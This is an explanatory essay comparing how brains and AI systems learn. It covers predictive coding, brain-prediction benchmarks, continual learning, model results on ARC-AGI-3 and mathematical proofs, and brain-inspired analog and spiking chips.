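Predictive coding deals with that problem by giving errors their own neurons. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the error neurons carry the difference between the predicted and actual activity. During learning, the network's activity settles into the pattern that minimizes the total squared error. Each synapse then changes in proportion to the error at one end and the activity at the other, both available locally.

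For example, in a chain of an input, one hidden unit and an output, with both weights equal to 1, an input of 1 would normally make the hidden unit and the output 1 as well. If the output is instead fixed at the correct value of 2, the hidden unit settles at 1.5, halfway between the value of 1 predicted from the input and the value of 2 that would explain the output. Each connection then has an error of 0.5, which it can correct without information from elsewhere in the network. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that under certain conditions the resulting weight changes come close to those of backpropagation.

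In 2024 Yuhang Song, Bogacz and colleagues argued that it is better when the two methods differ. In what they called prospective configuration, the activity first moves to where it should be after learning, and the weights then change to keep it there. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, though it can still smell the fish. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that both expectations share, so next time the bear would expect less smell too. With prospective configuration, the coming error in the smell prediction shows up during settling, and the network compensates for it. In their simulations of small networks, the method matched or beat backpropagation, with the clearest gains when examples arrived one at a time or were few.

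Predictive coding networks learn by prospective configuration, so evidence about how well they scale applies to both ideas. In 2024 Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding did about as well as backpropagation in image networks of five to seven layers. Predictive coding did worse in deeper networks, while backpropagation did better. A 2025 paper by Francesco Innocenti and colleagues made predictive coding work in networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple image sets that a shallow network can handle. The network also needs many rounds of computing to settle on each example, which is slow on a digital computer.

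Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. In one pass the network receives real data, such as a handwritten 7 with the label "7", and in the other it receives false data, such as the same digit with the label "4". Each layer adjusts its own weights to be more active for real data and less active for false data. To classify a new digit, the computer tries all ten labels and picks the one that produces the most activity.

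Hinton's networks misclassified about 1.4% of test images of handwritten digits, the same rate as with backpropagation, but training took about three times as many passes through the data. They misclassified 41% of small colour photographs, compared with 37% to 39% for backpropagation. Hinton presented these results as preliminary and did not expect the method to replace backpropagation where power is plentiful.

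Backpropagation was still the best method for training artificial networks when Etter surveyed the field in November 2025, but the brain may use a different one. Its rule may be one that nobody has found, one that works well in living tissue and badly on a GPU, or simply a worse one. In 2023 Hinton said that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's, because LLMs store far more facts than any person does, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. If he is right, the difference in learning rules is no reason to expect AI to fall short of the brain.

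### Predicting brain activity from a network

The way a network learns is separate from what it has learned. Researchers usually compare the contents of networks and brains by asking how well they can predict one from the other. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a typical procedure for vision:

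1. Show the same images to a monkey and to a network, and record the activity of the monkey's neurons and of the network's units.
2. Using four fifths of the images, find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best matches each neuron's response.
3. Use the same weights to predict the neuron's response to the remaining images. Repeat until every image has had a turn in the test set.
4. Correlate the predictions with the recordings, correct for noise and square the result.

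A neuron's response to the same image varies slightly each time the image is shown, so even a perfect model could not predict every recording exactly. If the raw correlation is 0.6 and noise limits the best possible correlation to 0.85, dividing the first by the second gives a corrected correlation of about 0.71. Its square is about 0.5, so the network explains about half of the variance that any model could explain.

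Much of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained a network to categorise objects without using any brain data. The 2023 review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that its units still accounted for more than 54% of the variance in monkeys' responses to images.

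Researchers soon turned such comparisons into a ranking called Brain-Score. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) explains that the ranking's vision scores drew on monkeys' responses to 2,560 images, each shown for a tenth of a second. The recordings came from 168 sites in IT and 88 in an earlier visual area. The ranking also counted how well each network matched behaviour.

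In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity in people reading or listening to language. The best model, a version of GPT-2, explained nearly all the variance not due to noise in two of the three main sets of recordings, but much less in the third. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the human language system also works by prediction.

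In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed that some of the high scores depended on how researchers divided the data. Brain activity changes slowly, so if neighbouring moments of a recording are split between the fitting set and the test set, a model can score well just because those moments are close in time. On data split this way, a trivial model that used only this timing information did better than the LLMs. Even networks with random weights had some success, which the team traced largely to sentence length and word position.

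Language models can predict activity in the visual cortex of both people and monkeys from captions of the pictures they are looking at. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) applied the same methods to four people and six macaques, using 1,000 captioned images, and found much the same pattern of results in both species. Some researchers have suggested, based on the predictions in people, that language partly organises human vision. But macaques have no language, so a successful prediction cannot by itself show that the visual system uses any. The predictions probably work because the captions and the neurons both reflect what is in the pictures.

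### Predicting the network from the brain

All these studies predict the brain's activity from the network's. Kohitij Kar's laboratory at York University in Toronto instead tried to predict the activity of a network's units from a monkey's neurons, which should also be possible if the network represents objects as the monkey does. Kar and Sabine Muzellec called this reverse predictivity and published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

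According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 realistic images of ten kinds of object, including faces, bears, cars and chairs, against varied backgrounds, and another 300 images of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. An earlier conference abstract, Muzellec and Kar's *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), reports that the recordings came from 288 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. The abstract compares these recordings with four networks of very different designs, from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, to a vision transformer.

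The best networks explained about 50% of the variance in the responses of neurons in two monkeys, but *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) reports that these same networks often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. Muzellec and Kar found no such asymmetry when they used one monkey's neurons to predict the other's.

They also found that the predictable units matter more for behaviour. In the conference abstract, the tenth of units that were easiest to predict were better than the hardest tenth at predicting which images people and monkeys would find difficult, based partly on tests of 80 people. So the networks seem to share some features with the brain and to have many others that the brain lacks or does not use in the same way.

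Researchers can read every unit in a network but only a few hundred sites in IT, so neurons nobody recorded might predict the units that the recorded ones miss. The comparison between monkeys only partly addresses this, since both samples of neurons were small. Kostousov and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained an image network in the usual way and found that 168 IT sites explained only 12% of the variance in its units. When they trained versions whose activity was concentrated in fewer independent patterns, the same sites explained up to 29%, so the 12% figure was at least partly due to the network.

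That improvement does not necessarily make the network more like a brain, because simpler activity is easier to predict from anything. The best results came from networks whose activity was even more concentrated than measurements of visual cortex suggest it should be. Forward prediction must also have fallen from roughly half of the variance to about a third, a loss that Kostousov and colleagues call modest. These figures follow from their combined score, 2FR/(F + R), where F is forward prediction and R is reverse prediction. The score rose only from about 20% to 31% while R rose from 12% to 29%.

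The usual ways of improving networks may widen the mismatch. Dodaro (2026), in *CIAN Seminars*, reports from a talk by Muzellec that enlarging networks and training them on a single task raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity. Training on several tasks that matter for behaviour helped prevent this drop.

### The debate over models of the brain

Some researchers now train networks directly on brain recordings. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes one such network as a "digital twin" of human neural activity, which predicts how the brain will respond to sights and sounds. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, as LLMs did. In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal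 of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

Mineault starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same representation of the world because they are all learning about the same world. If brains do so too, neuroscientists could wait for AI to improve. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) provides some support for this. It compared 162 networks and found that those with more features in common with the others also predicted monkey IT better, with a correlation of 0.74.

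But Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, argues that vision networks and brains are not on course to converge completely. Networks still explain only about half of the variance in IT responses, roughly as much as ten years ago. He cites a 2025 study by Drew Linsley and colleagues, which found that networks became worse at predicting IT neurons once they scored above about 70% on ImageNet. Another 2025 study found that more data kept making networks' behaviour more human-like, while their match with neurons levelled off. Mineault suggests that brains and networks share a small core of important features, and that networks add many fragile ones. Consistent with this, Muzellec and Kar found that the neurons' responses better predicted those of networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images.

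*Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 paper, proposes that the neocortex, like an LLM, learns by reducing errors in its predictions, and that its handling of attention resembles a hierarchy of transformer circuits. Even if this is correct, it means only that the two share a goal and a broadly similar layout. A brain and an LLM could both learn from prediction errors and still differ in how they work out which connections to change.

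The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick is more sceptical about using AI to explain the brain, since researchers do not fully understand the networks either. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). This seems too strong as a general rule, because researchers can inspect an artificial network, remove any part of it and run it again, which they can rarely do with a brain. They still have to do that work, though, even when a network has a high prediction score.

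### What similarity shows about mechanism

An artificial system's output can match a person's without showing that both used the same method, as Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. The same is true of two people multiplying 23 by 15. One can add 230 and 115 while the other adds 300 and 45, and both get 345. Their answers match on every problem, so nobody can tell from the answers which method each person used.

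Comparing intermediate steps gives limited evidence of whether two systems work the same way. If two people multiplied the same numbers by different methods, each person's intermediate results would help predict the other's over many problems, because all of them grow with the numbers being multiplied. Similarly, neurons and network units both respond to what is in an image, so regression can find a relationship between them even if they process the image differently. A good prediction shows that the two systems carry some of the same information, but a failed prediction, after allowing for noise and missing recordings, is stronger evidence of a difference.

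Researchers can learn more about the mechanism by intervening. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), Harvard researchers took networks that had predicted neurons equally well and used each to design images that should make a monkey's neuron fire at 11 chosen rates, some far outside its normal range. Some networks did this better than others. Researchers can also remove parts of a network. The human brain has areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and many networks have units with similar preferences. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* (2026) found that those units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain areas' responses, so units and brain areas with similar preferences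 may not be counterparts.

Similar activity is even weaker evidence of a similar learning rule. The 162 vision networks had different designs and training goals, yet they shared many features, probably because the features reflect the visual world. A brain could arrive at the same features without anything like backpropagation. Brains and artificial networks represent some of the same things even though they probably learn by different rules.

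Linsley and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, networks became better at recognising objects while becoming less like the part of the brain that recognises them. This may be the most telling result for the question of what AI could eventually do, because it shows that engineers have been able to improve AI, at least in vision, without making it more like the brain.

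## Learning after training ends

A brain's synapses keep changing throughout life, while developers normally fix an LLM's weights before anyone uses it. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares an LLM to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but can't form lasting new memories. Many researchers think AI must be able to keep learning after training before it can reach AGI.

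### What counts as continual learning

Continual learning means lasting gains in knowledge and skill during use. Several other methods can look like it from the outside. Suppose an LLM working in a company's accounts department discovers that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. There are several places where that lesson could end up:

| Method | Where the lesson goes | Do the weights change? | How it can be lost |
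|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The context window | No | The conversation ends |
| Written notes | A file that software loads into each new context | No | The notes outgrow the context, or the model misreads them |
| Retrieval | A database that software searches for relevant passages | No | The search misses it |
| Periodic retraining | The next model's weights, if the lesson is in the training data | Yes, often months later | Later training overwrites it |
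| Continual learning | The weights of the model at work | Yes, during the work | Later learning overwrites it |

Another forum essay, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, argues that notes, long contexts and regular new models will be enough for most purposes. In its example, which uses invented but reasonable numbers, a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and condense them. If developers could release a new model every hour, this process would be almost the same as continual learning.

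The essay concedes that notes work only moderately well so far. To write good ones, a model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself would lack and write it down briefly.

### Why new learning destroys old learning

Developers could keep training a model on whatever it encounters. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned before. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and it soon could no longer do the sums it had learned first.

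A unit that multiplies two inputs by separate weights and adds the results shows how learning a new fact can overwrite an old one. Both weights start at 1, so inputs of 1 and 1 give the correct output for the old fact, 2. The new fact is that inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Training on the new fact alone raises the first weight to 3 but leaves the second at 1, because the second weight doesn't affect the output when its input is 0. The old inputs now give 4 instead of 2. Alternating between the two facts during training would have produced weights of 3 and −1, which give the correct output for both.

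Brains seem to mix new learning with old in a similar way. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records events quickly and replays them during sleep and rest to the cortex, which changes slowly and mixes the new material with the old. After surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he kept most of his older memories but could form almost no lasting memories of new events. Recordings from sleeping rats show cells in the hippocampus repeating patterns of activity from the animals' earlier runs. Synapses that matter for old memories may also become harder to change. Neuroscientists have not settled how much each process contributes to preserving memories, and people still forget a great deal.

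Developers can copy the replay by mixing old training data with the new, but this takes a lot of compute for a large model and requires keeping the old data. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that AI may need replay less than people do. A person can hold perhaps ten items in mind at once, so the brain has to store lessons elsewhere quickly, whereas a context window can hold several books.

### How many examples people and models need

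People learn language from far less data than language models do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the child's efficiency, because children also see and touch what people are talking about, and no child knows as much as Llama.

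After this training, an LLM can often pick up a new notation or writing style from a few examples in its context, so the inefficiency is mostly in changing the weights. An ideal continual learner would change its weights from as few examples as an LLM needs in context, as people sometimes do after a single experience.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that an LLM cannot acquire "real" continual learning by imitating people who have it. He means more by this than keeping track of facts. His examples include AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. In both cases a learning rule permanently changes the weights or synapses, new ideas build on earlier ones, and the learner discovers things that nobody showed it. Byrnes points out that no set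 of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert.

His argument runs as follows:

1. A program learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, and updates its weights as it goes.
2. A transformer trains on a record of the program's play over a million steps, from the first clumsy moves onwards. It learns to predict each next move.
3. The developer fixes the transformer's weights and lets it play.
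4. To go on improving as the program would, the transformer has to work out what the program's weights would be after millions more updates, and which move they would produce. It has to do this without changing its own weights.

Byrnes thinks the last step is impossible in practice because each update depends on the one before, so the only practical way to find the result of millions of updates is to perform them. A system that did so would be running the original learning algorithm rather than imitating it. He accepts that a transformer can imitate a few updates, and that an LLM can write like someone who has spent a month on a new branch of mathematics. But he claims it cannot imitate the learning that takes place over that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to fields nobody has written about.

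Several commenters pointed to experiments in which transformers trained on records of other systems' learning. Byrnes proposed testing whether a transformer could surpass the best play in its training records if those records ended before the original system had finished improving. He had not found a paper that showed this, and one commenter who had cited a graph as an example agreed that the graph did not show it. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network on 50-step records of a method for learning to choose among slot machines, and the network kept learning up to step 100. However, that method only has to track how often each machine has been tried and how well it paid. A network can hold those few numbers in its activity, but not the millions of weights of a larger learner.

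The argument does not rule out a system that adds a separate algorithm for updating an LLM's weights. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually invent real continual learning, and he warns readers not to conclude that LLMs could never become superintelligent.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which developers remove everything related to linear algebra, the mathematics of tables of numbers called matrices, from an LLM's training data. After training, they put several linear algebra textbooks in the LLM's context and ask it questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the LLM would fail.

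His reason is the limited depth of a transformer. While the network computes one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 4 at the 72nd word cannot use what layer 7 computed about the 12th. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another. For example, an eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix only scales when it multiplies them, so understanding eigenvectors requires some grasp of matrix multiplication. If a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them to build each new concept on the last, it can build ten new concepts. For the next token, it starts again from the first layer with the same weights, so it is no more familiar with the textbooks than before.

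When a student reads the same books, her synapses change, so a page she could not understand in the first week makes sense in the fifth. Byrnes adds that the student's notes would not help her earlier self much, because she would still need weeks of study to understand them.

One commenter replied that the depth limit applies only to a single token. When the last layers reach an insight, the model can write it down for the first layers to read, so a long enough text allows any number of steps in sequence. If the model wrote itself a good explanation of matrices, its early layers might form a usable concept of a matrix, and the results stored from reading that passage would serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations. He argued that the model's own notes only make the textbook longer, and that the model still has one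 pass per token to understand it. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass.

The commenter also suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers and to notice when it had not understood something. He conceded that current models are bad at this and that the method might be very inefficient. Byrnes believes that no training method, including reinforcement learning, can teach a network with fixed weights to do what a long-running learning algorithm does.

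Finally, the commenter argued that AI could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. In training, LLMs already learned the well-developed concepts of statistics, machine learning and the engineering of fast software, and many possible improvements need few new concepts. This is compatible with everything Byrnes argued, and it matters more for the near future than the thought experiment does.

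The disagreement about linear algebra is about whether a model must grasp a concept in one pass to use it. A pupil can multiply matrices by following the rule step by step, long before understanding what the result means, and an LLM could do the same in writing. Byrnes accepts that an LLM could in principle carry out any computation this way, but he doubts that following rules it does not understand would lead it to new mathematics.

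Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The nearest evidence comes from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, given a grammar book, a word list and example sentences in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of the grammar book came from its example translations rather than its explanations. This fits Byrnes's view that models make poor use of unfamiliar explanations. But a new language is an easier test than a new branch of mathematics, because the model's training already covers concepts such as nouns and verbs.

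### Changing the weights during use

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, describes a fast way to move a document from a model's context into its weights. The method uses an adapter, a small correction added to the existing weights. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter can be the product of two thin tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which together hold 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

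Researchers usually train such an adapter until the model gives the same answers without the document as it would with the document in its context. This takes many rounds of backpropagation for every document. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a second network, with 309 million weights, to read a document and produce the adapter directly.

They tested it on a Google model with 2 billion weights:

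- **Reading comprehension:** On a standard set of questions about short passages, the model with an adapter scored 82.5% as well as it did with the passage in its context. Making the adapter took less than a second. The usual method took about 40 seconds even when the researchers trained it on the very question they would ask, and more than 100 seconds when they did not.
- **Finding a hidden number:** The model can read about 8,000 tokens at once, but with adapters it recalled a number hidden in documents of up to 40,000 tokens almost perfectly. The second network had trained for this test only on documents of up to 256 tokens.
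- **Memory:** To answer a question about a document of 128,000 tokens, the model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the document in its context and less than 50 megabytes with adapters.

These results show that a model can absorb information quickly, but they do not resolve Byrnes's objection, made in the same discussion, that the method falls short of real continual learning. The adapter copies what the model already understands when it reads the document. If the model cannot make sense of a linear algebra textbook with the text in its context window, an adapter that reproduces its answers will not help. A better test would let the model absorb one chapter and then read the next with its changed weights, so that later concepts could build on earlier ones. Doc-to-LoRA instead divides long documents into pieces and processes each one separately.

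Google researchers have built models that come closer to this. In their Titans design, part of the network updates its own weights whenever it receives unexpected input. A later design, Hope, has several parts that update at different rates, loosely like the hippocampus and the cortex. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports a test in which models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in their context. An ordinary model lost much of its ability to translate Manchu once the Kalamang material was added, while a version with parts that updated at three different rates, as in Hope, kept nearly all of it. The largest Titans model had only 760 million weights, and Hope was tried on models with up to 8 billion.

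Designs like these would also be expensive to run. A chip works efficiently when it can use each weight it fetches from memory for hundreds of users at once, which it can't do with weights that differ for each user. Small adapters reduce this problem because most weights stay the same for everyone.

The July 2026 paper *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Two of the methods left the weights alone and rewrote the model's instructions or a written playbook. Others trained it on examples, used reinforcement learning or compressed its context. The tests covered four ways in which the world can change:

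| What changes | Test | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Using software tools, then financial questions, then biology | Self-distillation, which trains on new examples while keeping the model close to its earlier outputs, finished at or above the starting score on all three | Rewritten instructions raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage |
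| Particular facts | Facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia | A form of reinforcement learning gained up to 6.2 points on changed facts without harming the rest | Self-distillation halved the score on facts that had not changed, from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| A slow trend | Predicting from annual reports whether a share price will rise | Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, where guessing gives about 50% | Reinforcement learning made predictions worse |
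| The results of the model's own actions | Linked steps in an email program | A playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5% | Success fell to near zero on ten-step tasks |

No method did well on every test. Self-distillation protects old skills by holding the model close to its earlier outputs, but this makes updating harder when some of those outputs are out of date. A good continual learning method has to identify which of the model's beliefs a new fact should change, and none of these methods did so reliably. The tests used small models, mostly without step-by-step reasoning, so the ranking could differ for the best models of 2026.

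### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and must work out by trial and error what each action does and what the goal is. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, the set has 25 public games and 110 private ones, of which the organisers keep 55 for their own tests and 55 for a competition.

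The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score by comparing how many actions a player needs with how many people new to the game need. The score for a level is the square of the player's efficiency. If a typical person needs 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model is half as efficient and scores 25%. This makes the benchmark a rare direct comparison of how much experience people and models need to learn something new.

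When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses long histories. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same effect in an older model. GPT-6 Astra's scores depended more on this difference in memory than on the amount of reasoning. With its earlier reasoning available, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score with notes alone. Notes evidently still lose a lot of information, as *Prosaic Continual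 Learning* acknowledges.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after it could finish the games. But the model's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus small bonuses.

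So a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world from less experience than a person needs, without updating its weights as it plays. This is strong evidence against the idea that LLMs only repeat what they saw in training. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's argument, which is about learning that takes months or years, in which each concept depends on several others that are also new. People spent about ten minutes on each game, and the designers used only basic ideas any player would already have.

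### Whether the 2026 proofs contain new concepts

Mathematics is a harder test, because some famous problems have needed new concepts. Physics World cites Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Andrew Wiles had to develop many new tools. In March 2026 Byrnes noted that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not yet produced any useful new concepts.

Most results in the following months applied old ideas to new problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the disproof used existing mathematical tools, though their use on this problem appeared to be new. An amateur also used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem with a formula that was well known in related areas. But Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in Scientific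 American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the solution had led to "a new way to think about large numbers". A new combination of ideas can become a new concept if people find it useful enough, so the line between the two is not sharp.

Much bigger results came in the autumn. In October OpenAI published a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had long expected even the weaker version to require new concepts. Number theorists who studied the proof found that it instead uncovered hidden connections between existing ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One of them, Alexander Dunn, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known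 ideas".

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it the next day and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell.

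That judgement is provisional. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The code could contain a new concept that nobody has recognised. Mathematicians could look for one by searching the code for definitions that many later steps use but that are missing from the existing literature. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people understanding and that this one does not. Their complaint is about what people have learned from the proof, and it leaves open what ideas the model used to find it.

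The proof does show how much written text can extend what a model can do. In ordinary prose, it would run to more than 250,000 pages, about 100 times what fits in a context of a million tokens. Claude could not have read all of that at once, so the work must have relied on earlier results stored outside the model. This supports the commenter who said that writing lets a model reason for far more steps than it has layers, at least where the concepts are already in its weights. Alpöge also guided the work for months, although he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

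Byrnes's description of LLMs as good at using existing concepts and poor at inventing them has therefore proved fairly accurate, but this weakness has turned out to limit them less than it seemed it would. As recently as October, Tao said the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI. If existing ideas were enough for the Riemann hypothesis, they may be enough for much AI research too.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however, because most research has no check as reliable as the proof checker Lean. Lean rejects every invalid step, so a model can build on thousands of its own results without inheriting their mistakes. Byrnes made a similar point about an earlier system, noting that people did mathematics for centuries without a proof checker.

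## What brain-inspired chips and algorithms have achieved

Current AI achieved all this on conventional chips, while other engineers have spent decades building machines more like the brain. An article in Communications of the ACM predicted that the von Neumann architecture would begin to lose its dominance by 2020 as chips modelled on the brain took over, but this has not happened.

A brain-inspired design could do the same computation with less energy or time, or it could let a machine do something it couldn't do before. Only a new ability would suggest that current AI lacks something the brain has.

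### Computing inside the memory

Analog in-memory computing copies the synapse's combination of storage and processing with a grid of tiny devices, each of which stores a weight as an electrical conductance. The devices may be memristors, whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, or cells of phase-change or flash memory. The grid multiplies and adds as follows:

1. Before use, engineers set each device's conductance to represent one weight.
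2. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, one to each row of the grid.
3. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance.
4. The currents in a column add up on a shared wire.
5. A converter at the end of the wire turns the total into a digital number.

If two inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the devices have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, the currents are 2 and 3 microamps and the wire carries their sum, 5 microamps. All the columns work at once, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 devices does a million multiplications without fetching a weight.

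In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described a chip with 35 million phase-change devices that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. At that efficiency, a multiplication and addition together use about 0.16 picojoules, compared with about 0.7 on a fully busy H100 and 200 on an H100 serving one user. The team used five of the chips to run a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights almost as accurately as ordinary software does.

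Larger gains have come from simulations. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for a grid of cells that store numbers as electric charge and perform a transformer's attention step. According to the abstract quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, attention took up to 100 times less time and 10,000 times less energy than on GPUs, in a model about as good as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The paper's supplement describes circuit simulations rather than a finished chip, and the figures cover only the attention step.

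Capacity is improving too. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a block of flash memory that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a model with 70 billion weights would fit on about 18 chips of 800 square millimetres each, if the chips contained only this memory.

The main weakness of analog chips is precision. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026), Li, Wu and Chen name three sources of error: converters that round too coarsely, noise in the inputs, and devices that can hold only a limited number of distinct values. Retraining a whole model to tolerate these errors takes a lot of computation. They leave the main weights unchanged and train a small adapter to compensate, which improved results on models with up to 8 billion weights. Earlier analog studies of LLMs used models with 1 to 3 billion, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital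 Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026).

The gain from analog chips is therefore in energy and time rather than ability.

### How a spiking neuron works

Most neuromorphic chips also copy the brain's signals. In an ordinary artificial network, every unit passes on a number at every step. A spiking neuron, like a real one, sends nothing until its voltage reaches a threshold. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give a standard simplified version:

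vₜ₊₁ = λvₜ − Vsₜ + xₜ₊₁

Here v is the neuron's voltage, x is its input and V is the threshold. The factor λ makes the voltage leak away over time, and s is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise. Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the input is 0.5 at every step. The voltage rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and then to about 1.36, so the neuron fires at the third step. At the next step, the formula adds the new input and subtracts 1, which leaves a voltage of about 0.72. If the input were 0.05 per step, the voltage would level off at 0.5 and the neuron would never fire.

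A silent neuron adds nothing to the neurons it connects to, so a chip can save energy by skipping those connections and not fetching their weights. If 80% of the neurons are silent, a chip that skips all their connections does a fifth of the work.

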